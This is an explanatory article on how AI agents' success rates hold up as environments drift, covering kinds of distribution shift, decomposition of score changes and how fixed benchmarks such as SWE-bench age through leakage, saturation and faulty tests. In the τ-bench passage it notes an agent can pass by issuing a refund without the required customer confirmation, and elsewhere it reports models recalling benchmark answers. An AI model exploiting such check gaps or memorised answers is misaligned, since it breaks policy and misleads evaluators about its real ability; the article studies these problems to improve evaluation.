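# How AI agents perform as the world changes, and how tests could change with them

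## What does it mean for an AI agent to be robust over time?

An AI agent is a language model that a control program connects to tools, so that it can take several steps in an environment to complete a task. Developers usually test an agent on a fixed set of tasks and then use it for months. Meanwhile, websites change their layout, suppliers revise their tools, managers rewrite rules and customers start asking for different things. An agent is robust over time, or *temporally robust*, to the extent that it keeps its success rate as these changes happen. Most of the vocabulary for these changes comes from an older branch of statistics and machine learning, which studies predictive models whose data change after training.

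### The agent and its environment

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, adopts a definition from Wooldridge and Jennings that is older than language models. They define an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. On this view, an agent works in a loop: it observes, decides, acts, and adjusts its next step based on the result. A single call to a language model has no such loop, and neither does a script that runs the same way whatever happens. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *harness* for the software that runs the loop and the tools. Agents often also have memory and some means of planning, as Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*. Success and failure depend on all these parts together, so the same model in a different harness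 counts as a different agent.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act does not define the term "AI agent". The European Data Protection Supervisor, however, describes agentic systems as ones that reason, plan and coordinate actions "in changing environments".

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle orders and refunds in a simulated online shop with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money. The agent cannot see the database directly, so it has to look up her orders with a tool. It also has to consult the shop's written policy and talk to her (a second language model plays the customer).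 The policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to verify her identity even if she supplies her user ID, and to get an explicit yes before it changes anything in the database.

The database, tools, policy and customers together make up the agent's *environment*. A *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task, compares the final database with the one correct final state. For Mei Davis, the water bottle should be returned and nothing else changed. The verifier also checks that the agent told her the two amounts she asked about. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is incomplete, because an agent can break the policy by issuing the right return without asking for confirmation and still pass. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached about 61% in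 the simulated shop in 2024, a figure that is now only of historical interest.

A success rate always refers to some collection of tasks. In a working shop, those tasks follow the *task distribution*, which is how often each kind of task occurs in use at a given time. It might be 80% order tracking and 20% disputed refunds in May, and a different mix by September.

### Kinds of shift

For a predictive model, statisticians write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct outcome. In the shop, $x$ is the customer's request together with the order it concerns, and $y$ is what ought to happen: a refund, an exchange, a refusal. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives how often each pairing occurs, and it factors in two ways:

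$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets them out as follows, with the shop examples added:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs $p(x)$ change while $p(y \mid x)$ stays put. The shop opens in a second country and messages arrive in a new language, but any given request deserves the same answer as before.
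- **Prior probability shift.** The frequency of outcomes $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays put. A disease becomes more common and its symptoms remain the same; or a faulty batch of kettles raises the share of requests that deserve a refund, and those requests read just as they always did.
- **Concept shift.** The rule $p(y \mid x)$ changes while the inputs stay put. The shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, and a request on day 20, word for word the same as last month's, must now end in a refusal.

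Researchers disagree about whether the classification matters in practice. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, argues that it is not essential, because Bayes's rule ties $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(x \mid y)$. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, argue that different shifts need different remedies. Their example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and in Maryland it is right 61% of the time. If Maryland has more of the people who were always hard to classify, giving such people more weight in the old data may help. If people with the same demographics have different chances of a job in the two states, the old data are misleading, and someone has to collect new labels or find better predictors.

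The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Žliobaitė considers a learner that receives the true label after every prediction and can keep retraining, so it can respond to a change without diagnosing the cause. A shop agent with a frozen model gets no such labels. Somebody has to decide whether to rewrite its instructions, repair a tool or train it on a neglected kind of request, and the right choice depends a good deal on the kind of shift.

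The scheme also fits agents less well than classifiers, because a classifier outputs $y$ directly, whereas an agent has to bring $y$ about through tools. If the shop's developers rename a field in the refund tool, the customer's request and the right refund stay the same, but the call that worked yesterday now returns an error. So for an agent, *drift* is a change over time in the task distribution or in what counts as success on a task, which includes both which actions succeed and which result is right.

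### Tempo

Žliobaitė explains the common patterns of drift through a newspaper reader called Kate. In *sudden* drift, her interests change overnight when she gets an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand. In *gradual* drift, she slowly becomes interested in buying a flat, and property news takes a growing share of her reading while her old interests fade, so the old and new states coexist for a while. *Incremental* drift passes through many intermediate states, each so close to the last that the change is noticeable only over a long period. In *recurring* drift, her interest in the biographies of Formula 1 drivers returns after races, though nobody could say exactly when or for which drivers.

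Drift can be sudden, as when a new refund policy takes effect at midnight; gradual, as when customers move from typed messages to photographs of the damage; or recurring, as when a fraud scheme disappears and resurfaces. Žliobaitė does not count as drift random noise or seasonality that can be predicted with certainty. A rush of returns in the same week every January is therefore not drift, since the shop can plan for it. A summer peak in ice-cream sales counts as drift if its start depends on the weather.

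How fast a drift is depends on how speed is measured. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) counts the samples that arrive before the new state is established. By that measure, a change that takes a week lasts 70,000 requests in a shop that gets 10,000 a day and 70 in a shop that gets ten. In the smaller shop, the first few cases of a gradual drift will be very hard to tell from noise. Terminology is also inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" as a term that some researchers use for a changed rule and others for any sudden drift.

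### What can change around an agent

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal agent as a core model plus tools, memory, learned skills and policy constraints. It notes that each of these five parts can change on its own while the user's tasks also drift. For the shop, these changes could look like this:

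| What changes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Task mix | After a sale, exchanges outnumber cancellations |
| Interfaces and tools | A developer renames a field in the refund tool |
| Rules | The return window shrinks from 30 days to 14 |
| Facts | Prices, stock and delivery times move |
| User preferences | A regular customer who used to accept store credit now wants cash |
| Opponents | Fraudsters find out which story gets a refund without a receipt |
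| The agent itself | The provider replaces the underlying model with a new version |

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses "interface drift" for harmless changes to tools that preserve their meaning, such as new parameter names, reworded descriptions or extra tools in the list. There is some evidence that problems of this sort are common. Qian and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhu and colleagues of 998 bug reports from agent frameworks, which attributes 33% of failures to misuse of an API (the interface through which one program calls another) and 22% to incompatible APIs. Only the second category clearly involves mismatched versions, and bug reports about frameworks don't measure how often agents fail in use, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

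An agent's stored procedures can become outdated even if nobody edits them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, notes that a correct skill may begin to fail because the APIs, data formats or workflows around it have changed, and that an attacker can exploit this by tampering with those surroundings rather than the skill itself. Changes also spread from one part to another. Qian and colleagues imagine a reimbursement agent whose tool drops a setting that kept reports for 30 days and instead requires a policy marked "strict". For one user, the agent hits an error and stops. For another, it has stored a monthly-report procedure that relies on the old setting, and its attempts at repair may corrupt the report tables and carry the outdated rule into later compliance checks. The example isn't based on measurements, but it shows why the same change can be trivial for one user and damaging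 for another.

Unlike the other entries in the table, fraudsters react to the agent, and drift caused by such reactions is called *responsive drift*. The last row, a model update by the provider, isn't strictly drift if the tasks and the standard of success stay the same. It looks the same as drift in the shop's records, though, because refunds that went through in March fail in April.

Robustness over time is distinct from two related problems. The first is inconsistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes *consistency*, whether a system behaves the same way in repeated runs under identical conditions, from *robustness*, whether it degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions depart from normal. GPT-4o's score in the simulated shop fell from 61% to about 25% when Yao and colleagues counted a task as a success only if all eight attempts succeeded, even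 though nothing in the shop had changed between attempts.

The other is an agent that loses track of what it is doing within one long task. The trade publication TechInformed quotes a benchmark paper, *The Agent's Marathon*, according to which language-model agents "remain brittle in long-horizon tasks". This kind of failure can occur on the first day in an unchanging environment, whereas drift can make an agent fail even a two-step task. A simple check is to run an unchanged agent on the same long task in January and again in June, using a frozen copy of the environment. If it fails equally often, the passage of time is not the cause. Some cases have features of both problems. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) studies hazards that spread and conditions that change during a single task. Temporal robustness concerns how an agent performs across many separate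 tasks as weeks pass.

### Splitting a change in the success rate

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds less often in June than in January. Either the shop now gets more of the tasks the agent was always bad at, or the agent has got worse at tasks of the same type, or both. We can use simple algebra to calculate how much each contributed to the drop.

Sort the tasks into types. Let $P_t$ be the share of a type at time $t$, and $s_t$ the agent's success rate on that type. The overall success rate is the sum of $P_t s_t$ over all types, so the change since time 0 is

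$$\sum P_t s_t - \sum P_0 s_0.$$

Now subtract and add $\sum P_t s_0$, the success rate that the agent would have had with the new mix of tasks and its old abilities. Regrouping gives

$$\underbrace{\sum (P_t - P_0)\,s_0}_{\text{task-mix part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum P_t\,(s_t - s_0)}_{\text{within-task part}}.$$

Say that type A is order tracking, on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and type B is disputed refunds, on which it succeeds 40% of the time. In January the mix is 80/20:

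$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80.$$

By April the mix has moved to 50/50 and nothing else is different:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

The agent has lost 15 points although it does every type of task as well as before. Then the shop changes its tracking tool, and success on type A falls to 70%:

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55.$$

Of the 25 points lost since January, 15 come from the change in task mix, $(-0.3)(0.9) + (0.3)(0.4) = -0.15$, and 10 come from lower performance within tasks, $0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.10$. A new adapter for the tracking tool could recover the 10 points. Recovering the other 15 would take an agent that is better at disputed refunds, which the current one has handled poorly from the start.

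The arithmetic is much older than language models. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives it from the product rule for finite differences and shows that it also appears in genetics, economics and demography. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa split differences between death rates into a part due to the composition of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). In machine learning, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term "sub-population shift" for the move from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix, in which the groups stay the same and only their weights change.

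The total is exact, but the sizes of the parts rest on a convention. The formula above values the change of mix at the old success rates. One could as well value it at the new ones and weight the fall on type A by the old mix. Kitagawa's two-part version takes averages of old and new. She also has a three-part version, which keeps the old values throughout and reports the remainder as an interaction. For the shop, in percentage points:

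| Convention | Task mix | Within task | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rates, new mix | −15 | −10 | none | −25 |
| New rates, old mix | −9 | −16 | none | −25 |
| Averages | −12 | −13 | none | −25 |
| Three-part | −15 | −16 | +6 | −25 |

Whether the task mix or the tool change accounts for more of the drop therefore depends on the convention. No fact settles which convention is right, because the tool change does more damage in a shop that mostly tracks orders, and the two changes happened together. Anyone who reports the split should say which convention they used and use it consistently.

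The split also depends on how tasks are sorted into types. If disputed refunds become harder on average, say because more of them involve two orders at once, the loss is counted as a within-task change, although a finer sorting would have shown a change of mix. Entirely new types have no value for $s_0$ in the formula. When the shop starts to sell gift cards, for example, the agent has no old success rate on them. Cai and colleagues face the same problem with predictive models. They compare old and new performance only on inputs common to both periods and give the unfamiliar inputs a separate term, which seems the right approach for agents too.

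The split also doesn't identify causes. Frank stresses that the identity only describes a change, and that interpreting it causally requires further assumptions. A within-task loss of 10 points could come from the renamed field, a stricter policy or a model update in the same week. To tell these apart, the shop would have to undo one change at a time, for example by running the old model with the new tool.

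## Why can a fixed benchmark not show how an agent will do later?

A fixed benchmark is a test whose tasks and scoring do not change after release. Its score estimates how often an agent succeeds on one collection of tasks in one state of the environment. Anyone who reads the score as a forecast assumes that later work will resemble that collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, break this assumption into parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on an old test and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on a new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on the whole populations of tasks behind the two tests. Then

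$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The *adaptivity gap*, $L_S - L_D$, arises when developers tune their models against the old test. The *distribution gap*, $L_D - L_{D'}$, comes from differences between the two populations, and the last term comes from chance in which tasks are drawn. Chance is the easiest to deal with, because a bigger test reduces its effect. On a test of 115 tasks, the number in τ-bench's simulated shop, an agent with a true success rate of 80% will usually score within about 7 points of that, and more tasks would narrow the range. But a bigger test does not reduce the distribution gap if all its tasks come from last year's shop.

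### When only the task mix changes

Take the shop again, with its 90% success on order tracking and 40% on disputed refunds. If only the task mix changes, there is a limit to how far the overall success rate can move. Write $P$ for the old shares of the task types and $Q$ for the new ones. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum |Q - P|,$$

which is the share of the work that has moved from one type to another. Going from 80/20 to 50/50 gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$.

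The types that gained share gained $d$ in total, and the types that lost share lost $d$ in total. In the worst case, the agent always succeeded on the tasks that went away and always fails on their replacements, so its success rate falls by $d$. With $s$ for the success rate on each type, this gives

$$\left|\sum (Q - P)\,s\right| \le d(P,Q).$$

A tighter version multiplies $d$ by the gap between the agent's scores on its best and worst types. For the shop, this is $0.3 \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 0.15$, exactly the 15 points by which the score fell when the mix changed.

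The bound holds even for tasks nobody has tested. If questions about gift cards grow to 10% of requests and everything else keeps its proportions, the overall success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. If the benchmark reports results by type, a shop that counts its requests can get the exact figure without new tests by weighting the old success rates by the new mix.

The inequality doesn't help when rules or tools change. Suppose a developer renames a field in the tool that looks up orders, and the agent needs that tool for every task. The mix of tasks is the same as before, so $d = 0$, but the success rate can fall from 80% to zero. If we count a task on the old tool and the same task on the new tool as two different types, the inequality holds again, but every task has changed type, so $d = 1$ and the inequality allows any success rate. The benchmark still gives 80% because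 it runs on a frozen copy of the old tool.

### How the test itself ages

A fixed benchmark measures an old situation, and in practice it becomes worse at measuring even that. SWE-bench is probably the best-documented case. Released in 2023, it consists of 2,294 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change is correct. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to a task, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

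The projects are public, so their code, including the fixes, can end up in language models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix for each task and 15 turns to try to get the same details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced fixes or problem descriptions for certain tasks, sometimes word for word. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because the published transcripts are the strongest examples and an agent doing the tasks isn't prompted repeatedly for the answers.

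In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on disguised repositories. Their software rewords the issue, renames files, classes and functions consistently (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffles the order of definitions and rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the scores of all four models tested (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-v4-Flash) by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, the researchers repeated the test on issues that arose after the models' release. There the success rate stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps.

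That control makes leakage a much better explanation than difficulty. Still, renaming everything removes two kinds of familiarity, and the drop may reflect the loss of both. A model can remember a particular fix, which is useless for next month's bugs, or it can know a famous codebase well, which would help a developer who works on that codebase.

Leakage also varies between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, measures what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also occur in the original project. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share exceeds 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, and for eight other models it never does. Even a comparison between models becomes doubtful if only one of them remembers the answers. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic tried to correct for this by screening the SWE-bench sets for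 problems that Opus 4.7 seemed to have memorised and leaving those problems out of its headline scores. Using public code doesn't automatically make a test worthless, though. The tasks in *SWE Atlas* also come from public code, but their descriptions were rewritten, and the benchmark's own memorisation check found overlap far below what verbatim recall would produce.

Answers can also leak in more ordinary ways. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening by Aleithan and colleagues, in which 32.67% of successful patches involved a solution already given in the issue text or comments. The research organisation Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that, for its own runs, it deletes all project history after the date of the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix.

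Developers can overfit to a benchmark even if none of its tasks have leaked. Suppose a developer tries forty prompts on a 500-task benchmark and keeps the best one. If all forty have a true success rate of 80% and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 84% on average, and the extra 4 points will disappear on new tasks. Developers of agents have more to tune than developers of models do, because they can also change the harness, the tool descriptions and the retry rules.

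Then there is saturation, when a benchmark stops telling the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

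$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 have an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. This count depends on a debatable choice. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the standard error as if a test with $n$ tasks had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a 500-task benchmark with a top score of 80% and a fifth-best score of 75%, this gives an index of 0.85 ("high"), whereas using all 500 tasks would give 0.03 ("low"). In their sensitivity check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band when this setting changed, but the order from most to least saturated hardly moved, so the order is more reliable than the count.

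Older benchmarks are saturated more often (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), though this trend alone isn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that secret test data prevent saturation, but this is weak evidence because they had only four private benchmarks. They rightly add that saturation can be good news, because when every top model passes a valid test, models may have mastered the task. Saturation is still a problem for anyone choosing an agent, because two agents that tie at 95% in a shop that never changes may cope very differently with the next change of policy, and their scores won't show which will cope better.

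SWE-bench Verified took twenty months to become saturated. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the half year before February 2026, and in April Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, called the set saturated at 93.9% in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Scores rose faster on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. The best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public part in eight months. By mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

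### What the SWE-bench audits found

Some of the apparent difficulty of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came from faulty tasks. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Later that year, it reviewed SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Neither review used a random sample.

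| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them as suspect |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher); 249 (engineers) |
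| Share of the whole set | About 16% | 27.4%; 34.1% |

In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other faults. In one task with a narrow test, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In a task with a wide test, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check the fixes for three.

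The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI's model kept failing, where tests that reject correct answers are naturally more common. If the other 362 tasks were flawless, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. That is a better estimate, though probably too low, and it is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, when it called the error rate "relatively low". The SWE-bench Pro figures are also minimum estimates, since nobody at OpenAI reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figures, but it counts only tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, while OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are so thin that incomplete solutions pass.

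Faults and leakage seem to compound each other. If all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no model could score above 84%. A model that scores 93.9% fails about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 or so of the faulty ones. An agent can sometimes guess an unstated function name from the project's conventions, but it can also remember the name. In one task, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. The last points on such a benchmark therefore reward this kind of recall, which won't help with next year's issues.

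### The case for keeping a test fixed

Testers can only tell whether an agent has changed if its tasks and surroundings stay the same, as they do in a fixed test. If the shop's provider swaps in a new model in June, rerunning the old tasks with the old tools will show whether the new model is better at them, because a busy sale or a new refund policy can't affect the result. Other people can also repeat the measurement. But the harness has to stay the same too. When Epoch AI gave its SWE-bench Verified set-up a major upgrade in February 2026, with new tools and higher token limits, scores rose significantly on the same tasks.

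Rankings are also tougher than levels. The classic evidence is from image recognition and is now history, but nobody has done the experiment more carefully. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years. They took images from the same sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Yet the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

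$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2\%.$$

The best model on the old test scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new one, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, although they had benefited from the most tuning and should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop and that the new images were a little harder, though they can't exclude a form of overfitting that hurts every model equally. This counts in favour of fixed benchmarks, since tuning seems to have done little damage. But those classifiers learned from a fixed training set, whereas today's language models learn from large parts of the public web, which may include the test itself.

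In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a cheaper version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, would give the same leaderboard. The benchmark started with 50 agents in October 2025 and gained 51 more over three and a half months, many of them with new kinds of harness. For each new agent, Ndzomga selected the tasks on which earlier agents had a success rate between 30% and 70%, then compared the ranking on those tasks with the ranking on all 89. The two rankings were nearly the same. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.921 according to the paper's appendix and 0.975 according to a table in the main text. The agents' actual scores were harder to predict. Across the eight benchmarks in the study, the best method explained 90% of the variation in scores when it could learn from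 all the other agents, but 71% when it could learn only from earlier ones.

The 0.921 figure only measures how well part of a frozen benchmark agrees with the whole, because the agents changed over those months but the tasks did not. Some agreement is guaranteed, since the roughly 39 selected tasks are among the 89, and 39 tasks picked at random did just as well on Terminal-Bench. The result is useful for saving money on leaderboards, and it suggests that new kinds of harness largely preserve the ranking of agents. The study did not test whether the ranking would hold if the terminal's tools changed. Ndzomga also warns that the selected tasks become less suitable over time and that a large jump in capability could quickly make them obsolete.

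### Why a stable ranking does not give a success rate

Suppose three agents succeed on 80%, 76% and 70% of a shop's customer requests in January, and on 40%, 38% and 35% in June. Their order hasn't changed, so the rank correlation is 1, but even the best agent now fails on most requests. The shop can choose between agents using the ranking alone, but it needs a success rate to decide whether the chosen agent may issue refunds without a human check.

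Nobody can draw a straight line relating old scores to new ones, like the one for ImageNet, without testing on the new data first. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images and varied only how readily human annotators had to agree on the label. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, and in all three cases the new scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Someone who knew every old score, and knew that the ranking would hold, still could not have said within 14 points how accurate the models would be.

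There is also no guarantee that the ranking will hold for agents. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation, of why it held for images. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier has a single skill level $k$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

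where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test raises $\mu$ for everyone, so all the accuracies fall and the order stays put.

An agent's skill may vary by task, so the ranking of two agents can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of order tracking requests and 40% of disputed refunds, while agent B succeeds on 80% and 60%. In January, when 80% of requests are order tracking and 20% are disputed refunds, A leads by 80% to 76%. In April, when the split is 50/50, B leads by 70% to 65%, although neither agent has changed. Tool changes could alter the ranking even more abruptly, for instance if one agent's harness reads the current tool description before each call and another's relies on stored examples.

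The level of a benchmark score is unreliable even before anything has changed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four current maintainers of three SWE-bench projects would have rejected many code changes that had passed the automatic tests. Those projects account for only 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but similar problems have been found in other benchmarks. Ndzomga cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues which found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either could be passed without the skill being tested or were liable to give credit for wrong results.

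### A fixed test can contain change

A static test can capture some drift. Its designers can freeze a sequence of environment versions, each derived from the one before, and run the same tasks on every version. The web benchmark TimeWarp does this with successive versions of websites. For the shop, one version might have a 30-day return window and the next a 14-day window and a renamed refund field. Nothing in such a test changes after release, so it is as reproducible as any other fixed benchmark. It directly measures how far success falls on the same task when a rule or tool changes, which the total variation bound can't cover.

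A fixed benchmark that simulates change through a sequence of versions tests only the changes its designers thought of. An agent that copes with a renamed field may still fail when a shop merges two tools into one, and the benchmark can't show how often either change will happen. Once the benchmark is published, its later versions can also leak into training data, so an agent may already have seen changes that are meant to be new to it. Refreshed benchmarks, which receive new tasks on a schedule, are one way to address that problem. Responsive drift, in which people adapt to the agent's behavior, is harder to capture in a fixed test. Designers can record the stories that fraudsters told last year's agent, but the stories fraudsters tell the next agent will depend on what it accepts.

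## Is it enough to refresh the tasks regularly?

Refreshing a benchmark deals well with the problem that models may have seen the answers to a fixed test. But a shop still can't learn from the new scores whether the agent it already uses will cope with the next change of policy. Refreshing also makes scores harder to compare, because 70% on last month's tasks and 60% on this month's are results from two different tests.

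### Dated tasks and training cut-offs

The basic idea is to date every task and score a model only on tasks published after its training cut-off, the date its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. If a developer hasn't disclosed a model's cut-off, it uses the release date instead. LiveCodeBench asks for single programs, so it doesn't test agents, but the scheme works for agents too.

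*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) turns GitHub issues into tasks for coding agents without manual work. Software collects each issue with the code change that resolved it, and a language model works out how to install the project. A task is valid if at least one test fails before the human fix, every such test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. About 450,000 code changes yielded 21,336 tasks in 3,468 projects.

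The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) uses a small, recent selection of such tasks. Its February 2026 edition has 57 problems from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The leaderboard marks in red any results that include problems older than the model's release. The maintainers also turn off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, because an agent with web search could look up solutions it hasn't memorised.

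The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same problems. With 57 problems, chance differences in which issues came up that month can add a standard error of about 6 points.

As old tasks are removed, old models also stop receiving scores. In the February edition, 34 entries have scores and another 63, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, show "N/A".

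Forecasting benchmarks go furthest in preventing leakage. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, maintain a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about events that haven't happened when the models submit their forecasts, so no training set can contain the answers. But testers have to wait for the events, and can't reuse a question once the answer is known. Fresh questions also aren't necessarily the ones users care about. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report of a forecasting system, criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about the ratings of professional chess players.

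### Tasks that expire on the live web

A benchmark on the live web changes even if nobody updates it. *WebCanvas* (2024) retried 780 tasks from an older collection on the real websites and found that 96 had expired. WebVoyager, a popular set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, has aged too. *RMSWeb* (2026) excludes 55 of those tasks as outdated and beyond repair, and *Back to Basics* (2026) excludes 107, some because no agent could complete them from the researchers' network.

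Removing tasks can change a score a lot. In *Back to Basics*, the same agent scores 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remain, so anyone who compares the second score with one from the full set could mistake the 9 points gained by removing tasks for progress. The automatic judge accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 discarded tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge passed failures.

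Results also depend on the network an agent connects from. The researchers found that websites gave their agent more bot checks as requests from one address increased. They therefore waited two minutes between visits to the same site. They also removed nine sites from a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, because those sites blocked their network.

According to *An Illusion of Progress* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, scoring an agent by its intermediate steps becomes unreliable when pages change. Benchmark designers have found partial remedies for changes to the web. AssistantBench includes only tasks whose answers never change, but this excludes every question that needs current information. *RMSWeb* tests all its models in the same period, which makes the comparison fair, but nobody can repeat it on the same web a year later.

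*Mind2Web 2* (2025) checks only the information that an agent finally delivers. It also promises to update or replace tasks if changes to a website make them much harder or impossible, so that the benchmark keeps its intended level of difficulty. This is sensible for a test of general ability, but it would be a mistake for a test of temporal robustness, which needs the tasks that a redesign has made harder as evidence.

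### Three reasons for a lower score

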